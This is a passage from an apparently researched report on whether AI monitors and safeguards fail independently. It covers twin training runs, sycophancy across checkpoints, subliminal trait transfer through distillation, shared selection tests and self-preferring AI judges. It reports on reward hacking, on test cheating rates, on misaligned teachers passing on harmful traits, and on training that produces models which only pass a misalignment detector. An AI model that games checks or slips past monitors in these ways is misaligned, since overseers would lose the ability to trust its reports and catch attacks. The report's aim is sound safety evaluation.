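The automatic judge, WildGuard, is a more serious worry. It counted 53 percent of responses to the jailbreak prompts as non-refusals, but the figure falls to about 28 percent after correcting for errors found in a human audit. Twins often write nearly identical responses, so a repeated error by the judge could make them look more alike than they are. To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model had written each one. Twins were still more alike than models from separate runs, by 0.156 using the human labels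 and 0.203 using the judge's. The 95 percent interval for the human figure is wide, from 0.036 to 0.294, so the check supports the direction of the result much better than its size.

#### How often models fail, and where

Chang and colleagues attribute 49 percent of the variance in models' overall failure rates to the dataset, 32 percent to the pretraining run and 19 percent to the order of examples in post-training. The intervals are again wide, running from 12 to 70 percent for the dataset. So the choice of data has a large effect on how often a model fails but only a small effect on which prompts it fails on. This is possible because two models can fail equally often on different prompts.

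The distinction also shows why the correlations between profiles can't be used in the formula for n_eff. With r = 0.779, two unrelated models would count as only 1.12 independent ones. The correct input is the correlation between models' overall rates, which for twins on a given dataset is about 0.63 (32 / (32 + 19)).

Average scores can make separate runs look more interchangeable than they are. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with ten seeds at each of five sizes and found largely stable results, with some exceptions. At 410 million parameters, two seeds had spikes in their training loss and performed unusually. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) measures how much the predicted probabilities of these runs' final checkpoints differ, and the same two seeds are far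 from all the others. Several products built on one of those two checkpoints would all start from the same unusual model.

An individual profile is distinctive enough to identify the run behind it. When Chang and colleagues took one twin from each of the 75 runs and matched it to the most similar profile among the other twins, they found the right run every time. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, they still found it 98 percent of the time, on average. They were much worse at identifying the dataset, getting only 24 of 50 models right even with all the prompts and with each dataset's profile averaged over four models. They tested this only on models with the same kind of post-training, so it doesn't establish that a run remains recognisable after a developer tunes it for another purpose.

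The models in this study are also small by current standards, and three sizes up to one billion parameters aren't enough to show whether the lead of twins over separate runs would shrink or grow in larger models. The post-training stopped before reinforcement learning, which leading developers normally use. Twins also differ from successive checkpoints.

### Successive checkpoints of language models

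*Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (Nishida, Isonuma and Oda, 2025) followed seven language models, from 150 million to 13 billion parameters, through pretraining. Overall scores mostly rose, but on many individual questions a model kept switching between right and wrong answers until late in the run. The larger models weren't consistently steadier. Presumably the model rates a right and a wrong answer almost equally on many of these questions, so a small change in the weights is enough to change its answer.

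Neighbouring checkpoints don't fail on exactly the same questions. A majority vote among up to 20 of them gave steadier and slightly better answers. Averaging their weights into one model tended to improve scores more than voting did, which fits the idea that they share a loss basin. If high loss barriers had separated the checkpoints, the averaged model should have been much worse.

The largest test of successive checkpoints concerns sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user who disagrees but offers no new evidence. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) examined 741 checkpoints from the development of 30 models, from early pretraining to release. Its main test uses 240 short accounts of something a person did. Huang and Cai write the model's first verdict for it, either "wrong" or "acceptable". A user then states the opposite opinion or makes a neutral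 remark, and the model gives a second verdict. For each account, the effect of pressure is how much more readily the model abandons the first verdict after the opposing opinion than after the neutral remark.

Huang and Cai tested how well one checkpoint's 240 effects predict another's. Some agreement is trivial, because certain verdicts are easy to dislodge even without pressure. They therefore first predicted the second checkpoint's effects from the first one's answers without pressure, then added the first one's effects and measured the share of the remaining error that this removed. The score is 0 if the effects don't improve the prediction and 1 if they make it perfect.

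During pretraining, scores between neighbouring checkpoints were low. The OLMo, Apertus and SmolLM3 series had medians between 0.01 and 0.13, even at stages when the models gave way often. K2-Horizon was an exception, with medians of 0.60 and 0.43 for its two sizes, but its pattern from this stage predicted little about the released model. Across 29 of the 30 models, the last pretrained checkpoint predicted the released model with a median score of only 0.03.

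The pattern formed in post-training. Ai2 built Tülu 3 8B on Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. As a predictor of Tülu 3, its checkpoint after training on preferred answers removed 85 percent of the remaining error. Among models made from the same Llama weights by different post-training, the best predictor removed 19 percent. In one account, someone puts peanuts in cookies for an allergic friend. When the user disagreed with the first verdict, the probability that Hermes 3 would abandon it rose from 0.12 to 0.94. For Meta's own assistant, built on the same pretrained model, it rose only from 0.49 to 0.60.

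Differences between the comparisons may explain why this result seems to conflict with the near-perfect similarity of twins. Twins had the same post-training with the examples in a different order, while Hermes 3 and Meta's assistant were post-trained on different data with different methods. Huang and Cai also removed whatever they could predict from a model's answers without pressure. Those answers alone explained a median of 71 percent of the variation in a model's effects on the moral accounts. The correlation of 0.984 still includes that kind of shared difficulty. A model's refusals may also depend on its pretraining run in a way that its sycophancy doesn't.

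Two versions of Heron with nearly the same post-training will probably fail on nearly the same cases, but the studies together don't show that all checkpoints of one run share the same failures. If two versions had very different post-training, their common origin is a reason to suspect that they share failures, but it isn't enough to determine how many. An early pretraining checkpoint may also differ a good deal from a late one, though it will often be too weak to serve as a safeguard.

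Huang and Cai's results also provide some of the missing evidence on reinforcement learning. In most of the models they followed, reinforcement learning after preference training left the pattern largely unchanged, but in OLMo 2 32B it created most of the pattern. Five other OLMo models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without the usual fine-tuning, and their pretrained checkpoints predicted the released models much better than usual, with scores from 0.33 to 0.94. It would be risky to assume from these cases that reinforcement learning always preserves or always replaces earlier failures. Huang and Cai's intervals also reflect variation between test items, not between repeated training runs.

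A late checkpoint is still a good guide to the finished model for an evaluator with limited time. Huang and Cai listed the fifth of items on which the released Tülu 3 70B was most sensitive to pressure. In the same list for its preference-trained checkpoint, 90 percent of the items were also on the released model's list, compared with 50 percent for a model with different post-training from the same pretrained weights and 20 percent for a random choice. Because of this overlap, the checkpoint is a poor independent check on the released model.

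## How traits pass between models through data and distillation

A developer that wants a monitor more independent than another checkpoint can train one from new random weights. Heron Mini, the small model trained to imitate Heron's outputs, began this way. But a model's behaviour also depends on its training data. Data generated by another model may pass on some of that model's traits, even when the data has no visible connection to them.

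### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in April 2026. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else. They then fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the cat.

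Researchers call this subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues also found it when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers. When the teacher was misaligned, its student also produced harmful outputs, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations, according to Nature Asia's notice on the paper (2026). The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model, such as two copies of GPT-4.1.

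The number lists contain no references to cats, but the teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it picks. Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced the effect to the few places where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why shared weights matter, which Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, summarise. The idea is easiest to see with squared error. Suppose the teacher and student both start from weights θ₀, and learning the trait moves the teacher by a small step d. For some input, let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into the resulting change in the outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes a small gradient step s to reduce the squared difference,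 s is proportional to JᵀJd, so

s · d ∝ dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0.

The student's step therefore can't point away from the teacher's, whatever the input. At worst the two are at right angles, which happens when the teacher's step has no effect on the outputs for that input. Because d reduced the teacher's loss on the trait, a small enough step s won't increase the student's loss on it, to a first approximation.

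If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J, and the difference in outputs is no longer Jd. The theorem then doesn't apply, so it neither guarantees transfer nor rules it out.

### Transfer between separate training runs

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the two models have to share. They used small language models without chat training: versions of Pythia-160M that differ in their random starting weights, the order of their data or both, and one-billion-parameter OLMo models, some of which learned from different bodies of text. (They retrained two of the Pythia versions because the published ones had mislabelled seeds.)

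Tang and colleagues fine-tuned each teacher to prefer an animal, then trained students on filtered lists of numbers that the teacher had written. Control students learned from lists that the same model had written without the preference. The researchers counted a run as showing transfer if the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control did. The gain is the student's probability for the animal minus that of its matched control.

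| Teacher and student | Runs showing transfer | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same starting weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
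| OLMo: different starting weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo (different architectures) | 14% | 2.5 |

"Starting weights" in the table means the random numbers before pretraining, so only the same-model pairs come from a single training run. These pairs showed by far the strongest transfer, but some transfer remained under every change. When Pythia models differed in both starting weights and data order, 5,010 runs passed the test; by chance, more than 586 would pass only one time in twenty. The gain in those runs was usually less than a point, but the largest was 61 points.

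Tang and colleagues tried a wide range of training settings to find out whether any produced transfer, so the percentages don't show how likely transfer is in a real project. Among the Pythia models, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text.

Larger chat models show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the same million number lists, which a copy of the Qwen model had generated after being told to love cats. The Qwen student then named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. Each result comes from one seed, but the same gap appeared in smaller experiments with two seeds per student.

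Skills can pass between copies of a model too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen3.6 teacher to count letters with 97.6 percent accuracy, then fine-tuned students on its answers to unrelated instructions. A student built on the same Qwen model scored above its control's 26.6 percent but far below the teacher. A student built on Nemotron, an Nvidia model, scored 9.5 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for its control. Direct training raised Nemotron's accuracy to 80.9 percent, so it was able to learn the skill.

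Number lists are a narrow channel, so these results may overstate how much protection new starting weights provide. Other studies have found that preferences pass between model families more readily through ordinary language. The Nemotron result shows that language doesn't always transfer a trait, so a developer can't assume either transfer or independence.

### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

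Developers can also train a student on soft labels, the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token. Tang and colleagues tested a version in which the student continues a passage of ordinary text and the teacher supplies its probabilities at every step. Training then adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The researchers removed text that mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or associated words.

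Every student gave the animal a higher probability than its control did, whether or not it shared starting weights, data order or training text with the teacher. Same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. In a wider test of models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, a preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of those 30 pairs, the student picked up more of the preference from the different model than from a teacher built on the student's own base model.

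Soft labels can reveal the preference directly, which explains part of the transfer. A teacher that favours bears will give bear-related words a higher probability even when the text is about something else. In one variant, which used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each step, removing 43 animal-name tokens from the calculation greatly reduced transfer, and almost eliminated it from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M.

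So the soft-label result is weaker evidence than the number lists for a hidden signal between unrelated models, but it is still a strong reason not to treat a distilled model as independent. The student acquires the preference either way, and a developer who inspects only the training text won't see it.

Traits can also pass through a small amount of text. A few hundred distinct passages, each used several times, produced about 90 percent as much transfer as 20,000 passages did.

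### Good teachers and good students

Tang and colleagues also found that a model's ability to pass on a preference develops separately from its ability to acquire one during pretraining. Transfer through number lists between two copies of the same Pythia checkpoint stayed weak for much of the run and then rose sharply. Teachers built from the checkpoint at step 85,000 of 143,000 passed a stronger preference to later checkpoints than to copies of their own.

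The researchers then paired 13 checkpoints as teachers with the same 13 as students, and repeated this for 13 combinations of model and trait. They predicted the transfer in each pair by multiplying a score for the teacher by a score for the student, with a correction for how close the two checkpoints were in training. These predictions explained 90 to 97 percent of the variation in transfer among pairs they had held back.

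The difference was larger with soft labels. A teacher from step 2,000 passed its preference to late checkpoints, while late teachers passed almost nothing to a student from step 2,000, even though they had stronger preferences. Direction can also matter between finished models. Pythia-160M passed the bear preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them.

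Suppose Heron's developer fine-tunes one copy of Heron on another copy's outputs and finds no transfer. That result would not show that Heron's outputs are safe for training Kestrel, which the developer trained from a new seed. Heron's outputs could carry traits that Heron does not readily acquire through fine-tuning but Kestrel might. The developer would have to test Heron as the teacher and Kestrel as the student if it plans to use them that way.

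### Disputes over the mechanism

Researchers disagree about why subliminal learning happens, and some of the explanations imply that different starting weights should prevent it.

Nief and colleagues argue that this transfer is an artefact of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The "rank" sets how many weights are added. In their experiments, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the standing instruction given to the model. A student that had learned to favour wolves mentioned them in 50 percent of answers under the instruction used in its training, but in only 13 percent with no instruction, compared with 9 percent before training.

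The dependence on context is a good reason to test a student under several instructions, but later results count against the claim about LoRA. Feng's 2026 forum post, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, reports transfer at every rank and with full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues also found it with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M. Finding no transfer with one set of training settings is therefore weak evidence that a developer using other settings is safe. Results for Llama 3.1 8B also differ between studies. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in it, while Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, trained students that named the target animal almost every time.

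Hadley and Gultepe think the signal comes from accidental connections inside the model. An instruction to love owls happens to make certain numbers more likely, and a student with the same connections can pick up the love of owls from those numbers. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights before making the teacher and student from it. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, whereas the noise should have weakened it if meaningful associations carried the signal.

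They conclude that the teacher and student must share starting weights. The experiment supports the role of accidental connections but not this conclusion, because the teacher and student always had the same noise. Tang and colleagues tested models with different starting weights and found some transfer. They also found that part of the signal can be simple. When they replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random in the same proportions, Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92 percent of the usual preference, and OLMo students acquired 5 to 36 percent. Perhaps simple frequencies transfer between models more easily than accidental connections do, but nobody has established this.

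Brockers and colleagues separated the possible causes in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They gave it a second set of outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits, and the student learned only to match the teacher's meaningless outputs on random noise. The student could then recognise digits it had never seen. This worked even when the student's inner layers had different starting weights or a different architecture, as long as there were enough meaningless outputs. But a student with a new random set of digit outputs did no better than chance. Transfer therefore depended mostly on whether the two networks converted their internal calculations into outputs in compatible ways. Independently trained language models don't share output weights, and it isn't clear how closely the small network's results apply to them.

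Another theory is that an instruction acts like a fixed vector added to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank and colleagues report experiments in which such vectors were both necessary and sufficient for transfer. Hadley and Gultepe found this pattern when they created the teacher's preference by adding a vector, but not when they used an instruction.

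### What the experiments leave open

Most of this evidence concerns favourite animals, and the most systematic comparisons between training runs used small models without chat training. A tendency to overlook dangerous code may not pass between models in the same way as a preference for bears. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that when a student of an owl-loving teacher names owls, it may have acquired the preference or only a tendency to mention owls. Testing a teacher that hated owls would help distinguish the two.

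Tests that check only for the teacher's exact trait can also miss transfer. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers preferences for particular colours, animals and cities, and measured how much more likely each of 30 possible answers became in the student. In 75 percent of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could make the student favour green more strongly than emerald. They tested only teachers and students from the same checkpoint, but a developer who distils a monitor from a flawed teacher should probably test for related flaws as well.

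None of these experiments measured how often two safeguards linked in this way would miss the same attack.

### Distillation between companies

Ordinary distillation can pass on a teacher's mistakes without any hidden signal. When it happens between companies, customers may not know that one model learned from the other.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleges, for example, that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

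The alleged teacher models overlap. The agencies list Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as teachers for DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun, and GPT-5 as a teacher for DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. If they are right, a customer who uses a DeepSeek model to check one of Moonshot's Kimi models is using two models distilled from several of the same teachers, even if neither company ever used the other's outputs.

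There are reasons for caution about the details. The list for DeepSeek covers late 2024 to mid-2025 but includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. In July, before the advisory, researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for the claims about Kimi K3, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). Moonshot declined to comment on the advisory, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

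China's Commerce Ministry also called the accusations groundless and said that distillation is common practice worldwide, including among American companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). That may be a fair reply to a charge of theft, but widespread distillation would also make hidden links between companies more common, so their models would be less likely to be independent.

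Published records provide firmer evidence for particular cases. For *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and other documents. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In another, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. These papers show that some Qwen models learned from OpenAI models, but not that all of them did.

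A US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. An evaluator doesn't need to settle this disagreement, because distillation could contribute little to a model's overall ability and still shape how it responds to the particular attacks a monitor has to catch.

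### Beyond descent of weights

A training family should include two students of the same teacher, as well as the teacher and its students covered by the working definition, because a flaw in the teacher can reach both students even if they never exchanged data. A published dataset can also create this link. If two companies fine-tune models on the same collection of GPT-4o answers, those models share a teacher, even if neither company ever used GPT-4o itself.

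The definition still needs a threshold for how much learning from another model counts. A cut-off based only on the share of training data would be risky, since Nief and colleagues produced subliminal learning with 10,000 short number lists and Tang and colleagues needed only a few hundred passages with soft labels. A few model-written pages among trillions of tokens of pretraining text don't raise the same concern. A better test is what the teacher's outputs were used to teach. If they taught the student to refuse requests, judge dangerous actions or do anything else the safety argument relies on, the two models belong in one family. If a developer can't find out, it should report a possible link rather than assume independence.

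Human-written text can also be a common cause. If Heron and Kestrel both learned from text that contained almost no examples of some kind of attack, both might miss it. Shared text may also help traits pass from one model to another. Among OLMo models with different starting weights, 48 percent of runs showed transfer when the models had learned from the same text, compared with 37 percent when they had not. But in the study of twins, sharing a dataset made models' weaknesses only slightly more alike. Leading developers all use much of the same public text, so if shared text put models in the same family, hardly any separate families would remain. The evaluator should instead record it as a common cause that separate families may share.

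## Find out whether the systems were selected by the same tests

Two models that share no weights or teacher can still have the same defects if their developers used the same tests to decide which versions to keep. Heron and Kestrel would then belong to one selection family, even though they come from separate training runs.

### Where selection happens

Selection happens wherever a developer uses a score to keep, discard or adjust a model.

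| Step | What the developer does | What could link Heron and Kestrel |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning settings | Tries several data mixtures or lengths of training and keeps the best | The test that ranks the trials |
| Choosing a checkpoint | Continues with the highest-scoring saved copy | The test questions |
| Reward models | Trains one model to score answers, then trains another to get high scores | The reward model, or the human ratings behind it |
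| AI graders | Has a language model mark test answers or pick training examples | The grader and its instructions |
| Red-team prompts | Collects attacks that worked, trains against them and tries them again | The collection, or the people who wrote it |
| Release tests | Holds a model back until it reaches a threshold | The test and the threshold |

For each selection step, an evaluator should ask which test the developer used, whether both systems took it, and how many versions it eliminated. The number eliminated is easy to overlook, but it affects how much evidence a pass provides.

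### What a shared test leaves behind

Suppose 10 percent of newly trained monitors have a defect that the release test detects, 2 percent have one that it can't detect, and none has both. If the developer trains two monitors separately, both will be defective 1.4 percent of the time. In about 3 percent of those defective pairs, or (2/12)², the test can't detect either defect. If only monitors that pass the test are released, this is true of 100 percent of the defective pairs that remain.

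The test is still well worth running, but the remaining defects are more likely to coincide. Suppose there are twelve possible defects, each present in 1 percent of monitors and each letting through a different attack, and the test detects ten of them. The test reduces the chance that both monitors are defective from about 1 in 70 to 1 in 2,000, a 29-fold drop. But two defective monitors have the same defect 1 time in 12 before the test and 1 time in 2 after it, so the chance that both monitors have the same defect falls only about fivefold.

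In this example we know exactly how good the test is, so finding a defect in one released monitor doesn't change the probability of a defect in the other. Developers rarely know this. Suppose instead that a test leaves either none or 10 percent of the released monitors defective, with equal probability. Each monitor then has a 5 percent chance of being defective. If the failures were independent, both would be defective 0.25 percent of the time. The actual figure is 0.5 percent (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1), which is twice as high. If one monitor is defective, the test must have left 10 percent of released monitors defective, so the other's chance of being defective rises from 5 to 10 percent.

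This is a simple case of a model that Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, developed for separately written programs. Let ξ(x,t) be the probability that a random program still fails on input x after its authors have debugged it with a set of tests t. If each of two programs gets its own randomly chosen set, both fail on x with probability E[ξ]². If they share a set, the probability is

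E[ξ²] = E[ξ]² + Var(ξ).

The extra term is the variance in how well different sets of tests work. In the example, ξ is either 0 or 0.1, so E[ξ]² and Var(ξ) are both 0.25 percent.

The formula might suggest giving each system its own test. But suppose 10 percent of monitors start out defective, and the developer has two tests. Each test is equally likely to catch every defect or none, independently of the other.

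| How the developer uses the tests | A given monitor is defective | Both are defective |
|---|---|---|
| One test for both monitors | 5% | 0.5% |
| A different test for each monitor | 5% | 0.25% |
| Both tests for both monitors | 2.5% | 0.25% |

Using both tests on both monitors makes their failures more correlated than using a separate test on each, but joint failures are no more common and single failures are half as common. Independence is useful only for reducing joint failures, so a developer shouldn't withhold a good test from one system just to keep the systems different. The second test helps only if it catches things the first one misses. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues) shows that the benefit of combining methods depends on how good each one is and on the dependence between them.

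Some tests reduce diversity by design. Popov and Littlewood give the example of back-to-back testing, in which engineers run two programs on the same inputs and investigate any disagreement. This can find mistakes that only one program makes, but not mistakes that lead both to give the same wrong output.

### Rejecting a model or training it to pass

Training a model to pass a test can be much worse than only rejecting models that fail it, according to the forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*. In its example, 10 percent of the available training ideas produce an aligned model, and the test passes 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones. If the developer discards failed models and tries new ideas until a model passes, that model has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. If the developer instead penalises failing the test during training,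 the post argues that the chance will probably stay near 10 percent. The example assumes that a tiny change in the weights can get a misaligned model past the test, so training is likely to find that change instead of making the model aligned.

The 50 percent follows from Bayes' rule, but the 10 percent is a guess about how training behaves. There is some evidence that models learn to satisfy checks in unintended ways, which is called reward hacking. The security startup Gray Swan says models often pick up this habit in training. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that in Gray Swan's tests, the cheating rate was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, and in double digits for models from several other developers. If two developers use the same check to reward their models, both models could learn the same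 way around it.

A commenter on the forum post objects that the training ideas probably don't succeed or fail independently. In an extreme version, there is a 10 percent chance that every idea works and a 90 percent chance that none does. A developer that keeps trying until a model passes will always get one eventually, and the chance that the model is aligned is back to 10 percent. If two companies do this, their models are either both aligned or both misaligned, so the second model adds no protection.

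The number of models rejected before one passes is evidence about whether that model is aligned. A model that passes on the first attempt has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. If one model was rejected first, the chance is 10 percent, and if two were, it is about 1 percent. A developer that reports only the final pass leaves out the number of rejections.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that ordinary training objectives already include many rough measures of alignment. Developers therefore have to choose which measures to train on and which to hold out. The held-out measures are especially useful for comparing two systems, because neither system has learned to satisfy them.

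### The best of several checkpoints

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest test score also makes that score misleading. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and each one's test score is its true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. The highest score is then about 1.5 standard deviations of the noise too high on average. On a test of 1,000 prompts with a true pass rate of 95 percent, one standard deviation is 0.69 percentage points, so the highest score will average about 96.1 percent. With 100 checkpoints, the highest score is about 2.5 standard deviations too high on average.

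The bias is smaller if some checkpoints really are better. If true quality varies as much as the noise, the highest-scoring of ten checkpoints scores 1.1 standard deviations too high. The bias is also smaller if the checkpoints tend to fail on the same prompts, because luck that affects them all equally doesn't change which one scores highest. If the noise in their scores has correlation ρ, the original figure shrinks by a factor of √(1−ρ), to about 0.5 standard deviations when ρ is 0.9.

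A developer can remove selection bias by choosing a checkpoint with one set of prompts and measuring it with another, because noise in the second set had no influence on the choice. If the developer picks a different checkpoint after a disappointing result, the second set has become part of the selection and no longer gives an unbiased measurement.

The same bias affects estimates of joint failure. If the developer chose both Heron Guard and Kestrel by their scores on the same 1,000 attacks, it chose them partly because they happened to catch those attacks. Counting how many of those attacks get past both monitors will therefore tend to make the pair look safer than it is.

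### AI graders and similar models

Developers often have language models grade other models' answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these judges give higher marks to models that resemble themselves.

They measured similarity with Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which uses multiple-choice questions. The observed agreement is the chance that two models pick the same option if each chooses according to its own probabilities. If the models give option o the probabilities p₁(o) and p₂(o), then

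c_obs = the average over all questions of Σ p₁(o)p₂(o).

Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so CAPA corrects for the agreement we would expect from independent models. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and let m be the average of 1/(number of options − 1). Then

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1−a₁)(1−a₂)m

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp).

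c_exp adds the chance that both models pick the correct option to the chance that both pick the same wrong one. Suppose two models answer ten-option questions with complete confidence and each is right 70 percent of the time. Their expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/9 = 0.50. If they actually give the same answer to 75 percent of the questions, CAPA is 0.25/0.50 = 0.5. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and a negative score means they agree less often. Two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. CAPA assumes that an independent model is equally likely to be right on every question, so a positive score can partly reflect questions that are hard for everyone.

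Goel and colleagues used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test covering 14 subjects. Each of 39 models answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure how accurate and how similar the models were. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, compared with 67 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, with 51 percent correct compared with 41 percent.

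Some of this correlation is legitimate, because weak models are less similar to capable judges and also deserve lower marks. After controlling for accuracy, Goel and colleagues still found correlations of 0.35 to 0.65, all statistically significant. They note that this doesn't show that similarity causes the higher marks. Similarity probably plays some part, though, because a judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge and will tend to accept a wrong answer it would have given itself.

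Using one AI system to grade another during development can create the overlap that separate training was meant to avoid. Suppose Heron grades successive versions of Kestrel, and the developer fixes whatever Heron marks as wrong. The mistakes left in Kestrel will mostly be ones that Heron doesn't recognise, so Heron will be a poor monitor for Kestrel.

#### Later evidence on judges

A judge can appear biased towards its own model family when that family's answers are simply better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge one another's answers, with no judge marking its own. The obvious measure of bias, how much a judge favours its own family over the others, had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of that family's answers, so they instead compared how different judges rated the same family. All four families received more support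 from their own judge than from the others, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Judges also found their own family's text easier to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61 percent.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote which. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. The figure was 1.26 in a smaller test without marking criteria, and naming the models reduced the bias only slightly. The average was 1.27 for answers from either model in the judge's family, but this includes the judge's own answer, so it doesn't show how much a judge favours the other model in its family. Doctors hadn't finished their own review, so the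 study can't establish which judges were closest to the clinical truth.

Some of the preference that AI judges appear to show for their own answers comes from difficulty in telling right answers from wrong ones. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) used models of similar ability as a baseline and found that this removed almost 99 percent of the average self-preference on a mathematics test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 7 of the 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers. The cause matters for ranking models fairly, but much less for finding shared defects, because the judge misses the mistake in either case.

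More capable judges aren't reliably less biased toward their own output. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). The research group Epoch AI saw a similar problem when it gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard for its employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that no model met the standard on any task, and that the models preferred their own output to better human work, so a developer that let them choose between the two would have kept the worse version.

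In *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how AI agents respond to cyberattacks, however, GPT, Claude and Gemini judges gave no noticeable advantage to models from their own families. Their scores were within one point of a human expert's on 98 percent of the graded items. The benchmark's detailed marking scheme may have left less room for the judges' own preferences than the broad criteria Ansari and colleagues used, such as completeness and clinical utility.

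The comparison with a human expert matters because agreement among AI judges isn't enough to show that their judgements are sound. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, four judges ranked the models almost identically, with a concordance of 0.984 out of 1. Their agreement could reflect real differences in quality, as the study suggests, or a shared bias. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found that three AI judges agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did, but their shared pattern of judgement differed from the humans'.

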